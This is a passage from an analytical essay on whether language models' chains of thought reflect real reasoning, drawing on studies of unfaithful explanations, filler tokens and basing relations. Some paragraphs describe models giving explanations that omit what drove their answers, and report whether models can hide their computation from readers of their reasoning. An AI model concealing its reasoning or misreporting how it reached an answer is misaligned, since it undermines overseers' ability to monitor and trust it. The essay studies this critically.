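The maze result is stronger than the one about hints. An incomplete chain of thought may still contain the steps that led to the answer, but a search through another maze can't. Millière and Buckner contrast the result with a person writing a proof on paper, where each line is a key part of the input to the next. A reasoning model's text need not work that way, even if the model does worse without it.

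Kambhampati compares a model's intermediate text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. He told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model probably does "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If so, writing intermediate tokens would make the model more likely to retrieve a suitable continuation. The Decoder's *Researchers say AI's chains of thought are not signs of human-like reasoning* reports that he also compares the text to a Rorschach test, in which people see meaningful pictures in blots of ink.

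The maze experiments don't establish this larger theory. They show that meaningful steps aren't necessary for good results on one kind of task, but they don't show what the networks did instead. The networks might have used the extra forward passes for calculations unrelated to the words. They could also have done some step-by-step work while writing the answer, since a route is a list of moves and each move becomes input for the next. And small networks trained from scratch on a single type of puzzle may use text differently from a large model that learned from trillions of words.

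A 2024 study by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman found that a string of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. One task was to find whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A network can check many groups of three at once, and each dot gives it another place to do so. But dots can't carry an intermediate result, such as the position of the ball after each swap in the game with cups.

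According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely lowered the scores. But the other steps had more than a minimal effect, and a step that doesn't change the answer may still be a sensible check of an earlier result. A mathematician's notes may also include many pages that her theorem doesn't depend on.

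### Problems that are too hard for one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal's results suggest that a chain of thought should matter most when a problem needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. It should matter least for an easy question with a hint, because the model can copy the hinted answer in one pass regardless of what reasoning it writes.

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then had the model answer. On algebra problems the answer often changed, so the model must have been using the text. On easy science questions the answer rarely changed, presumably because the model could answer them without written steps. Larger models also tended to depend less on the text, as one would expect if they can do more in a single pass.

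METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, applied this idea to hints in 2025. Models could follow some of the hints only after a complicated calculation. When they used these hints, they almost always did the calculation in the chain of thought, where a reader could see it. The same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also distinguished text that rationalises an answer from text that does part of the computation. They found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when the task forced them to write out steps.

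Whether a model needs written steps to get its answer explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This finding doesn't count against the idea that hard problems make the text more informative, because the hint made even a hard question easy to answer. A model can copy a hinted answer, such as option C, without written steps, however difficult the question is.

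Even when information has to pass through the chain of thought, a person may not be able to read it there. A model could use words in unusual ways, and DeepSeek-R1 at first mixed languages, which shows that good answers don't depend on readable text. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought. Models will also need the text for fewer problems as they become able to do more in one pass.

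Still, on at least some tasks, the written steps are connected to how the model reaches its answer. When Nguyen and colleagues damaged the attention heads that choose rules, the model wrote incorrect steps and its answers became no better than guesses.

### From a made-up explanation to no reasoning

Some sceptics move from these findings to a conclusion about reasoning itself:

1. The model's account of how it got its answer is made up.
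2. If a system reasons its way to an answer, its account of how it did so isn't made up.
3. So the model didn't reason its way to the answer.

The argument is valid, but premise 2 is false of people. Maier's participants worked out how a pendulum could bring the cords together, but most of them then gave a wrong or empty account of where the idea came from. Hardly anyone would deny that they solved the problem by thinking. The premise would also imply that a child didn't reason if she can't say how she worked out where her friend was hiding, and that apes don't reason because they can't explain anything in words.

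Applied consistently, the argument would therefore also rule out reasoning in people who give false explanations of their answers. A false explanation shows that the speaker doesn't know, or doesn't report, what produced the answer. The answer might have come from a good inference, a bad one or a lucky guess. As Boghossian argued, what a thinker says about her reasons is only evidence of what moved her, so she can make an inference and still describe it wrongly.

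Sceptics have a better argument if they treat the text as evidence instead of as a requirement. How far a convincing chain of thought should raise our confidence that a model reasons depends on the ratio

P(convincing text | the model reasons) / P(convincing text | the model doesn't reason)

If a model that reasons would write text that looks like an argument 90% of the time, and one that doesn't reason would do so 30% of the time, seeing such text triples the odds that the model reasons. If both would do so 90% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay the same. Training on human solutions pushes this ratio towards 1, because it teaches a model to write text that looks like an argument regardless of the model's internal process.

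If a model would write similar steps whether or not it was reasoning, those steps are not evidence for or against reasoning. Someone with no other evidence should be as uncertain as before reading them. Kambhampati is right to object when people cite a fluent chain of thought as proof of reasoning, but his alternative explanation, approximate retrieval, needs evidence of its own.

Without reliable self-reports, it is also harder to tell whether models reason than whether people do. We have other evidence that people reason, including our own experience of solving problems and a long record of people responding sensibly to new situations. With models, researchers have to rely on altering problems and changing internal states, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California.

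A mathematical proof is a special case because the written argument is itself the answer. It can be evidence of an ability even if the model's descriptions of its own methods are all false.

### Acting because of an explanation

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that models' outputs systematically lack a basing relation, which is more basic than accurate self-reports. Even when a model gives a good explanation and takes a good action, he argues, it doesn't take the action because of the explanation. Nearly every account of inference requires a reasoner to hold the conclusion because of the premises, so if he is right, models systematically fail to meet that requirement.

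Chacón Sartori's evidence comes from two tasks. In one, a model tried to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them for the processor. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Each trial had ten rounds, and in each round the model gave a hypothesis and chose an action. He counted how often the action improved the result and how often the measurements matched the hypothesis.

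| Task | Action improved the result | Measurements matched the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In the first task, Claude Opus 4.5 could see only indirect signs of what was happening in the processor. It recommended a change that would let the processor handle several numbers at once, and predicted that the processor would wait less often for data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the measure of those waits stayed flat. In the second task, the model correctly recognised that a new setting had made training unstable. It then tried a standard remedy, and the error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

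These examples show why a fluent explanation shouldn't inspire much trust, but they concern whether the model was right about processors and neural networks, not whether it acted on what it had written. A false belief can still be the basis of an action or a conclusion. People once drained marshes because they believed that bad air caused malaria. Their theory was wrong, but draining the marshes reduced the disease, partly by luck, because mosquitoes breed in standing water.

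The second task also has a human counterpart. A doctor may correctly diagnose an infection, prescribe an antibiotic because of the diagnosis and find that the patient gets worse. The treatment failed, but it was based on the diagnosis. Chacón Sartori replies that a good doctor knows when she can't treat a disease, while the model recommends everything with the same confidence. This uniform confidence is a real weakness, but it is different from making recommendations that aren't based on the diagnosis.

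The figures don't support a complete separation between hypothesis and action either. If both percentages for the neural network cover the same rounds, the hypothesis and the action must both have succeeded in at least 50% of them, because 60 + 90 − 100 = 50. The experiment can't show whether the action in those rounds depended on the hypothesis. To find out, one would have to change the hypothesis in the model's own text, for example by replacing "training is unstable" with "training is too slow", and see whether the model chose a different action.

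Chacón Sartori acknowledges that his two tasks can show only that a model may succeed with a poor explanation or fail with a good one, not how common either is. Longer feedback also made the models worse, which he takes as a further sign that they don't base their actions on accumulated evidence. But the models could equally have had difficulty with long inputs, much as people struggle when given too many instructions at once.

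His treatment of human experts conflicts with his own standard. He describes a master craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why, and credits the craftsman with a basing relation because his actions come reliably from experience. Elsewhere he defines basing as a connection from explanation to action. By that definition the craftsman should fail, since he has no explanation to act on. So should a doctor whose diagnoses are better than her reasons for them, and Maier's participants, whose explanations came after they had tied the cords.

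If experience is enough for the craftsman, training might be enough for a model, provided that the model's actions depend on it in the right way. Requiring an explanation would exclude much of human skill as well as the models. Lindsey and colleagues' medical example tests basing better than either of his tasks, because suppressing the model's internal diagnosis changed the symptom it suggested checking.
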